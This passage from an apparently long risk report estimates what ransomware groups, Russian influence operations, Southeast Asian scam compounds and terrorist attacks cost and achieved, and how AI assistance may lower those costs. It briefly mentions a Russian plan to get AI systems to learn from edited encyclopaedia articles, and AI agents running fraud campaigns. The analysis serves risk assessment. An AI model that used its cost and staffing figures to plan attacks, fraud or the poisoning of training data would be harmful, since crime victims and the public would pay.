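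The model's group might earn less. LockBit, for some years the most active ransomware brand, accounted for about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, and victims paid $91 million, or about $53,000 per attack. At that rate the model's group would keep about $550,000 a year, enough for wages in Russia but not for a budget of $1.2 million. The model's number of successful attacks may also be too high, since LockBit's roughly 190 customers averaged about three victims each a year. Some of those customers were individuals, though, and in one American case one man extorted $1.9 million from at least twelve victims over three years.

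Such a group needs enough money to operate until its first ransom. Murray and colleagues assume that about 30% of victims pay, so each attempt has about a 1.9% chance of bringing in money. If attempts are independent, a group that makes 100 of them in six months has an 86% chance of at least one payment, typically worth several hundred thousand dollars. Wages for those six months cost $150,000, or $600,000 on the higher estimate. A new group could therefore start with well under $1 million if its members already have the skills.

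Causing a billion dollars of losses would take far more people and money. If each group caused $10.2 million of losses a year, it would take about 98 groups, or nearly a thousand people, working for a year at a total cost of $29 million to $117 million. Ransoms would pay for much of this, but someone would still have to recruit all those criminals without the police noticing. The losses would also come from over a thousand separate break-ins, so they might not count as one incident under California's law.

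Police action affects a gang's costs, but it has less effect on the ransomware trade as a whole. After an international operation disrupted LockBit in February 2024, the average ransom its customers collected fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. But according to Secureworks, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after the takedown. The cost of rebuilding (v in the earlier formula for staying power) seems to have been low for criminals who could move to another supplier.

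### How AI changed the estimates

Murray and colleagues then estimated how the four factors change when attackers have unrestricted access to AI. They considered the best systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest tasks they had chosen from two hacking tests. For the ransomware example, nine cybersecurity experts, of 43 approached, gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight kinds of attack, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible values.

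Expected losses rose with the AI of 2025 in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs. No single factor was mainly responsible:

- **Number of attackers.** More groups attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed.
- **Attempts per attacker.** This was never the main cause of a change. The language model's answers cited a greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure for extra attacks.
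- **Chance of success.** It rose in seven cases, and the exceptions were data theft by a lone professional and espionage by a leading state.
- **Loss per success.** The effect varied between cases. For the step of getting the victim to pay, the language model predicted almost no benefit, because payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurers.

These results don't fit well with the idea that AI mainly increases the number of attacks. A criminal group limited by staff time should gain a lot from software that does the work, since at $1,500 per attempt there are plenty of wages to save. But restraints such as arrest counted for more in the estimates, and a group would still face those if its labour were free. An AI system that did not fear prison might attack more often than estimated.

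The fall in two cases, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, deserves little weight. The language model predicted that AI tools would slow attackers down or mislead them, but some of the fall comes from the statistics. A lopsided range pulls an average upward. For the baseline of ten groups and a range of 1 to 40, the method's formula gives a mean of 13.5, if the ends of the range are treated as fixed limits:

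(1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5

The language model often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. If the best guess stays at ten groups, a range of 8 to 12 has a mean of 10, so expected losses fall by a quarter.

Because the ranges are lopsided, $102 million is also lower than the model's average loss. Applying the same formula to the number of groups, the attempts and the two losses, while leaving the success rate at 6.4%, gives about $180 million. Murray and colleagues ask readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. In the one case assessed by both human experts and the language model, the experts' estimates of the increase in loss were much larger, in places more than ten times the model's. The experts' answers had oddities too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

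The model has other limits when applied to serious harm. It does not include defenders who improve their tools in response. It also starts from existing crime, so it is of little use for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any improvement still gives zero. The model also uses average losses, although Murray and colleagues accept that losses per attack probably have a "fat tail", meaning that rare disasters make up much of the total. An average of $0.8 million therefore does not show how often one break-in might cost $1 billion.

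The study's AI is also out of date. The best score on one of the two tests was then only 12.5%, and the language model's answers about attacks on large infrastructure included the claim that AI could not yet help with sophisticated flaws. OpenAI's own description of Astra suggests that it can today, so the hypothetical stronger system may now be the better guide.

### What $1 million would have paid for

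One million dollars is RAND's ceiling for OC3 and the sum that the model gives its ransomware group.

| Operation | Estimated cost | Would $1 million have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-person ransomware group, wages only | $300,000 a year | Yes, for about three years |
| The same group, higher estimate | $1.2 million a year | For ten months, or longer with income from ransoms |
| Average attack studied by Rodriguez and colleagues, without SolarWinds | About $330,000 | Yes, with skilled staff |
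| Conti's campaigns | $1 million to $10 million | Only at the bottom of the range |
| SolarWinds, final phase alone | About $6.6 million | No |
| Stuxnet | No official figure | Almost certainly not, once spying and testing count |
| An OC5 operation at RAND's ceiling | $1 billion | No |

SolarWinds and Stuxnet probably cost more than a purely destructive attack would, because states also pay for secrecy and control.

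The Bangladesh Bank theft is missing from the table because nobody has published what it cost to prepare. It would be the most important entry because it is the only case here in which the attackers tried to steal about $1 billion from one victim. If a small skilled team could have prepared it for less than $1 million, an OC3 budget is enough to cause a serious harm of this kind, provided banks don't stop the transfers.

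## What influence operations have cost and what they achieved

Prosecutors and leakers have published budgets for several influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to shift opinion or behaviour through deceptive messages or accounts. Most of these budgets are Russian, partly because files from Russian contractors have leaked at least three times since 2014.

### Budgets and staff

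The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid people to post online under invented identities. Hackers released some of its internal documents in 2014. According to BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America*, the agency had more than 600 employees and was on pace to spend over $10 million that year. A separate budget for April 2014, the first month of a project aimed at American readers, came to over $75,000 for 25 employees and their expenses. BuzzFeed could not prove that the documents were genuine, and the supposed project leader denied working for the agency. But American prosecutors later dated the start of the project to the same month, which makes the documents more credible.

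The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018) alleges that by September 2016 the agency was submitting a budget of more than 73 million roubles ($1.25 million) a month to companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian catering businessman. The money paid for all of "Project Lakhta", which also covered audiences inside Russia and in other countries, so the figure overstates the monthly cost of interfering in the American election. The agency employed hundreds of people, and a little over 80 of them worked on the United States.

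The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*, which announced a complaint against Project Lakhta's chief accountant, puts the project's proposed budgets at more than $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, including more than $10 million for the last six months. The German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* gives the 2017 budget as $12.2 million, which leaves roughly $13 million for 2016. The 2018 budget was equivalent to over $20 million a year, so wide publicity about the agency's work in 2017 evidently did not persuade its funder to cut back.

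Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) summarises a report by the Russian business outlet RBC that the agency spent $2.3 million on its American operations over two years and had up to 90 people working on them at the height of the 2016 campaign. That is about $96,000 a month, or 8% of the monthly budget in the indictment. The percentage is rough because the two figures come from different sources and cover different periods.

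| Operation | Period | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, whole company | 2014 | Over $10 million, projected | Over 600 |
| Its American operations | Two years, to 2017 | $2.3 million | Up to 90 |
| Project Lakhta, all countries | January 2016 to June 2018 | Over $35 million, proposed | Hundreds |
| RT's payments to a company in Tennessee | 2023 to 2024 | Roughly $10 million, alleged | Not known |
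| Russian operations in Moldova | One year | $50 million to $80 million | Not known |

The fourth row comes from a 2024 American indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that staff of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, had secretly sent the money to a media company that published videos by American commentators. The Moldovan figure is from Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence*, an opinion article about leaked files, which puts Russian spending on the country at 5 to 8 billion roubles a year. The Kremlin planned to spend far more at home, according to leaked documents that the journalist Anastasiia Morozova examined, which allot up to €631 million to what officials called an "information war" inside Russia.

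China appears to rely more on permanent state employees. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of its national police with using fake accounts to harass critics abroad and spread propaganda. Such officers receive their salaries whether or not a campaign is running, so their work on a campaign has no separate price.

### Where the money went

Wages took up most of the Internet Research Agency's American budget. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* (2017) reports RBC's estimate that salaries came to nearly $1 million a year, or about $2 million of the $2.3 million budget. The agency spent about $120,000 (5%) on promoting its posts. About $80,000 (3.5%) went to some 100 American activists, who organised around 40 rallies, at about $2,000 each, without knowing who was paying them. That left about $100,000 for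 everything else. According to Talking Points Memo's *New complaint offers details on how Russia's internet trolls are financed*, the accountant's budgets for Project Lakhta as a whole also included travel, rent, furniture and computer infrastructure.

RBC's figures do not separate the cost of writing posts from the cost of running fake accounts, and the agency probably couldn't have separated them either, because the same people did both. According to the 2014 documents, each writer had to post 50 comments a day on news articles, maintain six Facebook accounts with at least three posts a day, and run ten Twitter accounts.

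Advertising was a minor expense for the agency, whichever figure is used. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) puts its spending on Facebook advertising between June 2015 and July 2017 at 5.8 million roubles or more, which the paper converts to $68,000. At the exchange rate the prosecutors used, that sum is about $99,000, much closer to RBC's figure of $120,000.

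Writers earned about $1,000 a month, so ninety of them would cost about $1.1 million a year. At the $50,000 a year an American employer might pay, they would have cost $4.5 million. If an AI system wrote the posts, there would be no wages to pay, and by RBC's figures the other costs of the two-year American operation were about $300,000.

Operations that use other people's audiences have a different balance between wages and other costs. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that works for the Russian presidential administration, ran much of the Doppelgänger campaign, which began in 2022. The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) describes the campaign's use of fake websites imitating established news media. The firm bought advertising to bring people to these sites. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) traced at least $338,000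 of its spending on Meta's platforms in the European Union after July 2023, nearly three times what the Internet Research Agency spent on promotion over two years. The advertisements brought 123,000 clicks, at about $2.75 each.

Staff were probably still a large expense for the firm. Euromaidan Press' *From Putin's office to your timeline* (2024) describes a team of 24 who only monitored opinion leaders, more than 1,000 of them in six languages. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for the firm, including writers, translators and video makers. The firm's total budget is not public, so the share spent on advertising is unknown. In the Tennessee case, the money went mainly to commentators who already had followers.

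### What the 2016 campaign changed

The most careful study of the results is by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the November election, then found out how they had voted. They counted the posts from Russian accounts in each respondent's Twitter feed and tested whether people who received more of these posts changed their opinions or votes more than others did.

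Eady and colleagues estimate that at least one Russian post appeared in the feeds of 32 million Americans during the eight months before the election. But 1% of the study's respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the posts, and 10% received 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

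Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's opinions, their votes, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Their best estimate was that exposure reduced Donald Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if users voted at the same rate as other people, a gain of 0.78 points among them would add roughly 0.16 points to his national vote.

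In 17 of 18 tests of opinion, Eady and colleagues could rule out a shift of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, but smaller shifts remain possible. A shift of a fifth would move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of opinion, which could matter in a close contest. The estimated shifts were much smaller.

The study did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, so the researchers do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They counted posts that appeared in a feed, whether or not the person read them. A few people, mostly loyal Republicans, received most of the posts, so the results depend heavily on them and can't show what the same posts would do to undecided voters. The study also leaves out the theft and publication of Democratic politicians' emails, and Facebook, where 126 million people may have seen Russian content.

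Other research has had mixed results. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) found significant differences in how people behaved on Twitter after contact with the agency's accounts. This is weak evidence of influence, because people who were becoming more interested in politics may have been more likely to run into the accounts. The paper also cites an earlier study of 1,239 Republican and Democratic users by Bail and colleagues, which found no evidence that the accounts changed opinions or votes. Eady and colleagues note that the earlier study's data covered a single month in 2017, after Twitter had removed many of the Russian accounts, which weakens its finding.

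### What newer operations claim

More recent evidence mostly shows how much an operation produced and how many people may have seen it. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report in which the Social Design Agency claims to have posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The firm's records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator", so if the figure is true, software must have posted nearly all of the comments.

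The firm measured its success with opinion polls. One target was for the far-right party Alternative for Germany to reach 20%. The party won about 21% in Germany's February 2025 election, which would count as a success by this measure even if no voter had seen the firm's posts. After the 2024 European elections, the firm's analysts claimed "serious success" on social networks but admitted that far-right gains might not help Russia, citing the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who supports Ukraine.

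In 2025 the firm spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. It claimed more than 86 million views worldwide in an internal report, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026). The firm reports to the officials who pay it, so it has a reason to exaggerate. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* cites one post on X with about 1.5 million views. Other posts carried the story too, so the larger figure is possible, but views don't show that anyone believed the story.

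Almost all the targets in the firm's plans for 2026 are for output. *Projects 2026*, a leaked planning file published in translation on Khodorkovsky's blog, lists 540 videos a month for a French project called "AI News" and 2,000 messages a month to place in discussions around opinion leaders. Another project would publish a German imitation of an encyclopaedia and try to get AI systems to learn from its edited articles. The file includes no costs and no targets for how many people should change their minds.

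### Too little money, or too little trust

A bigger budget might have made the 2016 Russian campaign work, but the extra posts would presumably have gone largely to strong Republicans, as the actual ones did. Most Russian posts reached people as retweets by ordinary accounts they already followed. Ten times as many posts would have given respondents in the study by Eady and colleagues about 40 a day in the last month before the election, compared with 141 from news organisations and politicians.

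Advertising can reach other voters, so the Social Design Agency's price of $2.75 a click gives a way to estimate what changing the result would have cost. Trump won in 2016 because of about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. About 39,000 people would have had to switch from one candidate to the other to reverse the outcome. The cost, assuming that the attacker knew in advance which states to target, depends on s, the share of clicks that change a vote:

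cost = 39,000 × $2.75 / s

Eady and colleagues cite research in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos moved votes by about 0.7 percentage points, and they treat this as an upper limit on the effect of the Russian posts. If 0.7% of clicks change a vote, the cost is about $15 million, which a state can easily afford. If one click in 10,000 changes a vote, the cost is about $1.1 billion. The campaign would also need 390 million clicks, or about 28 from every voter in the three states, which no budget could buy.

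The agency's documents suggest that s was very low. BuzzFeed quotes a report in which an employee concluded that readers of American news sites reacted very badly to pro-Russian comments and assumed that somebody had paid for them. Most of the comments were also in barely coherent English. A language model would now fix the English, but better grammar may not persuade readers who suspect a comment's motives.

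Later operations seem to have responded to this distrust. A 2023 planning document in the latest leak proposes dropping openly pro-Russian messages. The Social Design Agency has copied the design of newspapers that people already trust, and according to Laine and colleagues, the leaked chats discuss statements for retired French and American generals to make. The documents do not show whether the American knew whom he was dealing with. These tactics make sense if trust was the scarcer resource, because the firm could not earn trust itself and was trying to use the trust others had earned.

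Russian spending in Moldova is a rough test of what much more money can do. It came to between $20 and $35 a year for each of the country's roughly 2.4 million people, whereas the Internet Research Agency spent about half a cent a year for each American adult. Moldova's pro-European president still won re-election in 2024, and her party kept its majority in parliament in 2025. But a 2024 referendum on the goal of joining the European Union passed by less than one percentage point, so the spending may have changed many votes without changing the result. Veridica's article also describes widespread waste and corruption, so a well-run operation would need a smaller budget.

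The evidence therefore suggests that the American operation was limited mainly by a lack of audience and trust. In Moldova, where the budget was thousands of times larger per person, the effect is uncertain. In the terms used earlier, the American operation was access-gated because it lacked people's trust, which an attacker can partly buy by paying someone who already has it.

### Whether any operation caused serious harm

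Nobody has traced dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage to any influence operation with a known budget. The Department of Justice noted that its complaint about Project Lakhta did not allege any effect on the outcome of an election. Even a changed election result would count as a serious harm in this report only if somebody could show that deaths or losses followed from it.

The influence operation most likely to have contributed to serious harm was in Myanmar, where the army secretly ran Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. The pages may have made the killings more acceptable to the public, or easier to carry out. But the army already had soldiers and weapons, so the low cost of the pages can't be used to estimate what an attacker without an army would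 need.

To show that an influence operation caused a serious harm, an investigator must identify the deaths or losses, establish that participants had seen its messages, and have good reason to think they would not have acted without them. This is feasible for a riot, since police can question participants and examine their phones, but much harder for a gradual change in public opinion. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* notes that Russia runs several operations at once, with different methods and targets, so a researcher who found a change in British opinion would still have to work out which operation, if any, had caused it.

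Eady and colleagues point out that foreign interference can succeed by provoking a domestic reaction, such as a long public argument about whether an election was fair. The Social Design Agency's clients seem to value such reactions, since one leaked message presents frequent influence campaigns as a way to strengthen Russia's image as a global power. Nobody has found a good way to put a price on lost confidence in elections.

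The newest operations try to provoke a reaction more directly. In September 2025 six people travelled to Paris, placed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres, and left the country after a few days. A Serbian court later convicted three men, finding that Russian intelligence had directed them to incite unrest. The leaked files and the Serbian verdicts link Russia to at least four similar acts in France and Germany, including green paint on synagogues and hundreds of vandalised cars. The documents do not give costs, but flights, rooms and materials for six people for a few days would probably cost less than $20,000.

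If one such provocation set off a riot that killed dozens of people, it would be among the cheapest serious harms on record. None has so far, and most of the news coverage the organisers collected as proof of success was about the provocations themselves. But five attempts without a death are too few to show that the chance is negligible. James Pamment, who directs the institute at Lund University in Sweden that studied Doppelgänger, told Laine and colleagues that the documents show "a pattern of reckless escalation".

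## What large-scale fraud costs to run

Fraud depends on trust as much as propaganda does, but a fraudster needs the trust of only a few people, and only until they have sent the money. The main costs of an organised fraud are staff, premises, lists of people to contact, bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive payments, bribes, and the fees of launderers, who hide where the money came from.

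A simple formula gives the monthly profit:

profit = n[g(1 − q)(1 − λ) − w] − B

n is the number of workers, g is what victims lose to each worker in a month, q is the share of that money that banks or police freeze, and λ is the share that launderers keep. w is the monthly cost of a worker, and B is all other costs. Launderers who take a share of the proceeds cost nothing until a victim pays, so they lower the profit without raising the budget needed to start.

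### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

The largest known fraud operations are the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, guarded sites where workers defraud people online, often by befriending them and persuading them to put savings into fake cryptocurrency investments. *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026), a UN human rights office report, cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations in the region. Former workers told the office that a single compound could hold tens of thousands of people.

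Recruiters deceived most of these workers about the job or the conditions, and guards keep them from leaving, though INTERPOL notes that not all of them are captives. Forced labour saves wages, but the gangs have to pay for recruiters, walls and armed guards. The gangs also make money from the workers. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, lists ransoms paid by workers' families among the compounds' main sources of revenue, and OHCHR found that compounds buy and sell workers. For some workers, w may therefore be close to zero or negative.

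Some gangs got their premises cheaply. When the pandemic emptied the region's casinos and hotels, criminals who had used them for illegal gambling turned them into scam centres. Others built new sites, some of more than 500 acres, with their own supermarkets and restaurants. But fraud doesn't require anything so large. OHCHR describes operations in single apartments, and *New report shows how scam centres have become a global phenomenon* (2026), by the organised crime research group GI-TOC, mentions prison cells. Much of what a compound spends on its site probably goes on confining the workers, which a gang of willing fraudsters would not need to do.

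Scam-centre operators pay bribes to get building permits, land, and telephone and internet connections, and to move workers across borders. In a survey by Andriyanto and colleagues, 41% of the governments that responded named corrupt or complicit local officials as one of the conditions that let the centres operate.

A gang can also buy services it would once have had to build itself. An official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, quoted in Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026), compares the networks' operating model to "corporate franchising", with the same networks offering money laundering, people smuggling and data harvesting. Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian online marketplace for fraud tools and laundering, handled more than $24 billion in transactions in four years, according to OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia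 Hits Record High*. That sum includes laundered money, so it doesn't measure what fraudsters spent.

Police action has caused losses, but observers quoted by OHCHR say the centres quickly reopen or move after a raid and replace the workers the police release. The largest blow to a single organisation came in October 2025, when the United States indicted the businessman Chen Zhi, imposed sanctions on 146 people linked to his Prince Holding Group in Cambodia, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion.

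### How much the compounds take

Estimates of the losses differ widely, partly because they measure different things. UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Koroleva reports that UNODC's newest estimate, for 2025, is between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion. Part of the increase comes from counting more countries, since the newer figure also covers Australia and New Zealand. It includes losses to fraudsters outside the compounds and leaves out victims in Europe and America.

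OHCHR cites estimates of $43.8 billion a year for the industry in the Mekong region and $64 billion worldwide. It calls the larger figure "profits", while UN Geneva (2026), reporting on the same document, calls it "revenues". The difference matters because the gangs' costs are their revenue minus their profit.

INTERPOL puts global financial fraud in 2025 at $442 billion, according to The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP* (2026). GI-TOC says scam centres alone steal $1 trillion a year. The two figures can't both be right unless they are based on very different definitions of fraud, so any figure for the loss per worker at a scam compound is only rough.

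### Business email compromise and other small teams

Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into misdirecting a payment, takes far fewer people. Victims reported 24,768 cases in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per case, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In one much larger case, in April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, though the bank recalled the payment.

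The FBI's figures do not show how many people took part in each fraud, but two police operations against other kinds of fraud give an idea of how much money small groups can take. In December 2025 Indian police arrested six people over a call centre in Noida that had cheated more than 600 Americans out of at least $48.7 million. A month earlier, American police arrested 19 alleged members of a network that took over $40 million from more than 500 victims.

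The table divides losses by people. The email fraud row is an illustration, in which three people complete one average fraud a month.

| Operation | Losses or takings | People counted | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds, Mekong estimate | $43.8 billion a year | 300,000 | $146,000 a year |
| Compounds, worldwide estimate | $64 billion a year | 300,000 | $213,000 a year |
| UNODC's estimate for 2025 | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion a year | 300,000 | $294,000 to $380,000 a year |
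| Email fraud (illustration) | $1.5 million a year | 3 | $492,000 a year |
| American network | Over $40 million in total | 19 arrested | $2.1 million in total |
| Noida call centre | At least $48.7 million in total | 6 arrested | $8.1 million in total |

In each compound row, the worker count and the money don't cover exactly the same operations. The $213,000 per worker is probably too high, because it divides a worldwide total of $64 billion by a minimum of 300,000 workers in Southeast Asia alone. The error in the last two rows is larger, because the police rarely arrest everyone and the losses may have built up over several years. If the Noida call centre had 60 staff and ran for three years, its victims lost about $270,000 per worker per year, which is no more than the compounds' rate.

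The range for a compound worker is therefore about $150,000 to $400,000 a year. A small team that picks rich victims can probably do better, perhaps reaching about $1 million per person, like the ransomware group modelled by Murray and colleagues. The evidence doesn't show how many teams manage this.

At $213,000 in losses per worker per year, it would take about 4,700 people to cause a billion dollars of losses in a year. Assuming it costs $5,000 to $20,000 to house, guard and supply each worker, the total would be $23 million to $94 million. Money taken from the first victims could cover much of that.

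Extrapolating from these averages is risky. If g in the formula is $17,750 a month ($213,000 a year), banks freeze a tenth of the money and launderers keep a fifth of the rest, the gang is left with about $12,800 a month per worker before running costs. Food, guards and bribes can't plausibly cost nearly that much, so a gang should keep adding workers until the last one brings in barely more than he costs. Either the gangs can't get more workers or protection, or an extra worker brings in much less than the average one.

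### Labour, trust or cashing out

A fraud can run short of workers, time to win victims' trust, or ways to collect the money. Compounds quickly replace the workers they lose, which suggests that ordinary labour is not scarce, though workers with particular skills may be. Koroleva reports recruitment advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages.

Winning trust seems to take most of a compound's labour. Americans reported 61,559 cryptocurrency investment frauds to the FBI in 2025, with average losses of about $117,000. If a compound worker takes $213,000 a year from victims, and victims elsewhere lose as much as Americans do, each worker defrauds fewer than two people a year. At 3,000 working hours a year, that is about 1,650 hours per successful fraud, most of which must go on people who never pay. Average losses are probably smaller outside the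 United States, which would mean fewer hours per success, but hardly few enough to change the conclusion.

Email fraud needs little conversation, because the victim already trusts the colleague or supplier whom the criminal imitates. Collecting the money is harder, because banks can reverse a transfer if somebody reports it quickly enough. In 2025 the FBI's asset recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. A gang that lost that share of every theft would have to steal $2.4 million to collect $1 million, before paying its launderers. These cases are not typical, because the team acts mainly where victims come forward in time. The money it froze equalled less than 4% of all online fraud losses reported to the FBI that year.

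Criminals respond by moving money fast and changing accounts often. In a Chinese case described by Andriyanto and colleagues, a gang sent small test payments to check that an account still worked, moved the victims' money on within minutes, and replaced its accounts after a few days. Police arrested more than 20 suspects but froze only about $230,000. Reusing an account is risky. The bank could stop the Oregon payment because the FBI had already told it that the same account had received money from an earlier fraud. The account's owner was himself the victim of another scam, so the gang may have paid nothing for the account.

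Changes in reported losses fit this account. Between 2023 and 2025, as language models became cheap and widely available, losses to email fraud rose by only 3%, while losses to investment fraud rose by 89%, from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion. If writing convincing emails had been the main obstacle to email fraud, losses to it should have risen sharply. Investment fraud takes far more conversation, so cheaper writing would help it more, although the growth of the compounds alone could explain the increase.

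### What AI has replaced so far

Fraudsters now use AI for some of their writing and impersonation. Andriyanto and colleagues say that it replaces human interaction in the compounds "to some extent" and is changing the kind of worker the gangs recruit. The FBI describes criminals using chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations, and other AI tools to clone a relative's voice or make videos of celebrities recommending an investment. In 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues on a video call to get a payment from an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm.

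Victims linked 22,364 complaints to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses to online crime. AI-linked complaints made up 7% of losses to investment fraud and 1% of losses to email fraud. These figures are minimums, because many victims do not know they were dealing with a machine. The average loss in an AI-linked email fraud was $224,000, nearly twice the average for all email fraud. However, there were only 135 such cases, so a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

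INTERPOL (2026) says fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Even if the ratio is accurate, AI may not be the cause, since better-organised gangs probably adopt new tools first and would have earned more anyway. INTERPOL also warns that AI agents can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns on their own, but the FBI and UN figures mostly cover fraud run by people who use AI for parts of it.

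Other parts of the work still seem to depend on people. The gangs were still advertising for speakers of European languages, although chatbots write those languages well, perhaps because some victims want to talk by telephone or video. Somebody also has to open bank accounts or trick others into lending theirs. In about 725 cases in 2025, couriers collected cash or gold from victims in person, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 per case. If AI ran the whole fraud, the operators would save on guards, dormitories and many of the bribes, but they would still have to collect the money.

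### When many thefts amount to one serious harm

In 2025, people reported $17.7 billion in online fraud losses to the FBI, far above the billion dollars that marks a serious harm. But the money went to many separate gangs in 452,868 cases, and stopping any one gang would not have prevented most of the losses. It makes more sense to treat this total as ordinary crime on a very large scale. Thefts, like the losses from WannaCry, add up to one serious harm if a single cause, such as one organisation or one AI system, accounts for a billion dollars of them.

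A typical compound would not bring in $1 billion in a year. According to Euronews (2025), UNODC estimated that hundreds of industrial-scale centres brought in just under $40 billion in total. If there were 400, each took about $100 million on average, and ten under one owner would reach $1 billion. Prince Holding Group may have been large enough to do so. The bitcoins that the United States seized would have been worth $1.27 billion when the group acquired them, even at only $10,000 each. A court will have to decide how much of that came from fraud.

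Victims linked $893 million of losses to AI, close to a billion dollars, but different criminals used different tools, and they would have stolen some of the money without AI. If one AI system had carried out all those frauds by itself, its developer would have come close to causing a serious harm, even though no individual theft stood out.

To make a billion dollars in a year, a single email fraud operation would have to account for about a third of all the email fraud losses reported to the FBI. The 5% share that METR assumed for AI agents is only about $150 million. Reaching a billion with fewer thefts would require victims as rich as Bangladesh's central bank, and other banks watch such victims' payments more closely.

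Fraud can also cause deaths and serious injuries. OHCHR documents torture and sexual violence against compound workers, and a large compound could easily injure more than 50 people seriously. An AI system that replaced the workers would remove that harm but not the danger to the people it defrauded. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and referred 38 (1%) to a suicide intervention specialist. At the same rate, about 600 of the 61,559 people who reported such fraud that year would have needed that help. These are referrals, not deaths, but if one in ten of those 600 people had died, there would have been more than 50 deaths.

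## Cheap attacks that did great damage, and the ones that failed

Terrorists have killed dozens of people or caused a billion dollars of damage in a single morning, for less than the price of a new car. A fraud gang needs thousands of victims to take that much money. Comparing what an attacker spent with what the victims lost gives a cost-to-damage ratio. The most extreme ratios are the best evidence that R, the minimum resources needed to cause a serious harm, may be very low. But they are easy to misread because they leave out failed attempts and costs that other people paid.

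### What the attackers spent

The fullest accounts are of the September 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission staff's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, which drew on the plotters' bank statements and transfer records, concludes that they spent between $400,000 and $500,000, nearly all of it from al-Qaeda. About $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts and paid mostly for flight training, living expenses and travel. The Commonwealth's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* cites an early American estimate of $200,000. In 2003 a senior FBI official told the Senate that the hijackers had used another $200,000 to $300,000 in cash, a claim the Commission's staff attributed to error.

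The four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 spent less than £8,000 (about $14,000), according to the House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006). This covers their overseas trips, equipment, rent, car hire and travel in Britain. The attack killed 52 people, and the news site Rediff cites a report that put the wider cost, including the rescue and lost business and tourism, at many hundreds of millions of pounds.

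There are at least three figures for the cost of the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. United Nations monitors estimated $10,000. *The March 11 Train Bombings in Madrid* (Clifford, 2006), an article for staff of the US National Security Agency based on press reports of the Spanish indictment, gives €54,271. HeraldNet's *29 charged in 2004 train bombings that killed 191 in Madrid*, which reports on the same indictment, gives about $120,000.

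Of these attacks, the lorry bomb that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) set off at Bishopsgate, in the City of London, in 1993 did the most damage relative to its cost. The Commonwealth puts the bomb's cost at £3,000 and the damage to property at over £1 billion, more than 300,000 times as much. Both figures are round and should be read as orders of magnitude.

| Attack | What the attackers spent | Harm |
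|---|---|---|
| Bishopsgate, 1993 | About £3,000 (The Commonwealth) | Over £1 billion of property damage (The Commonwealth) |
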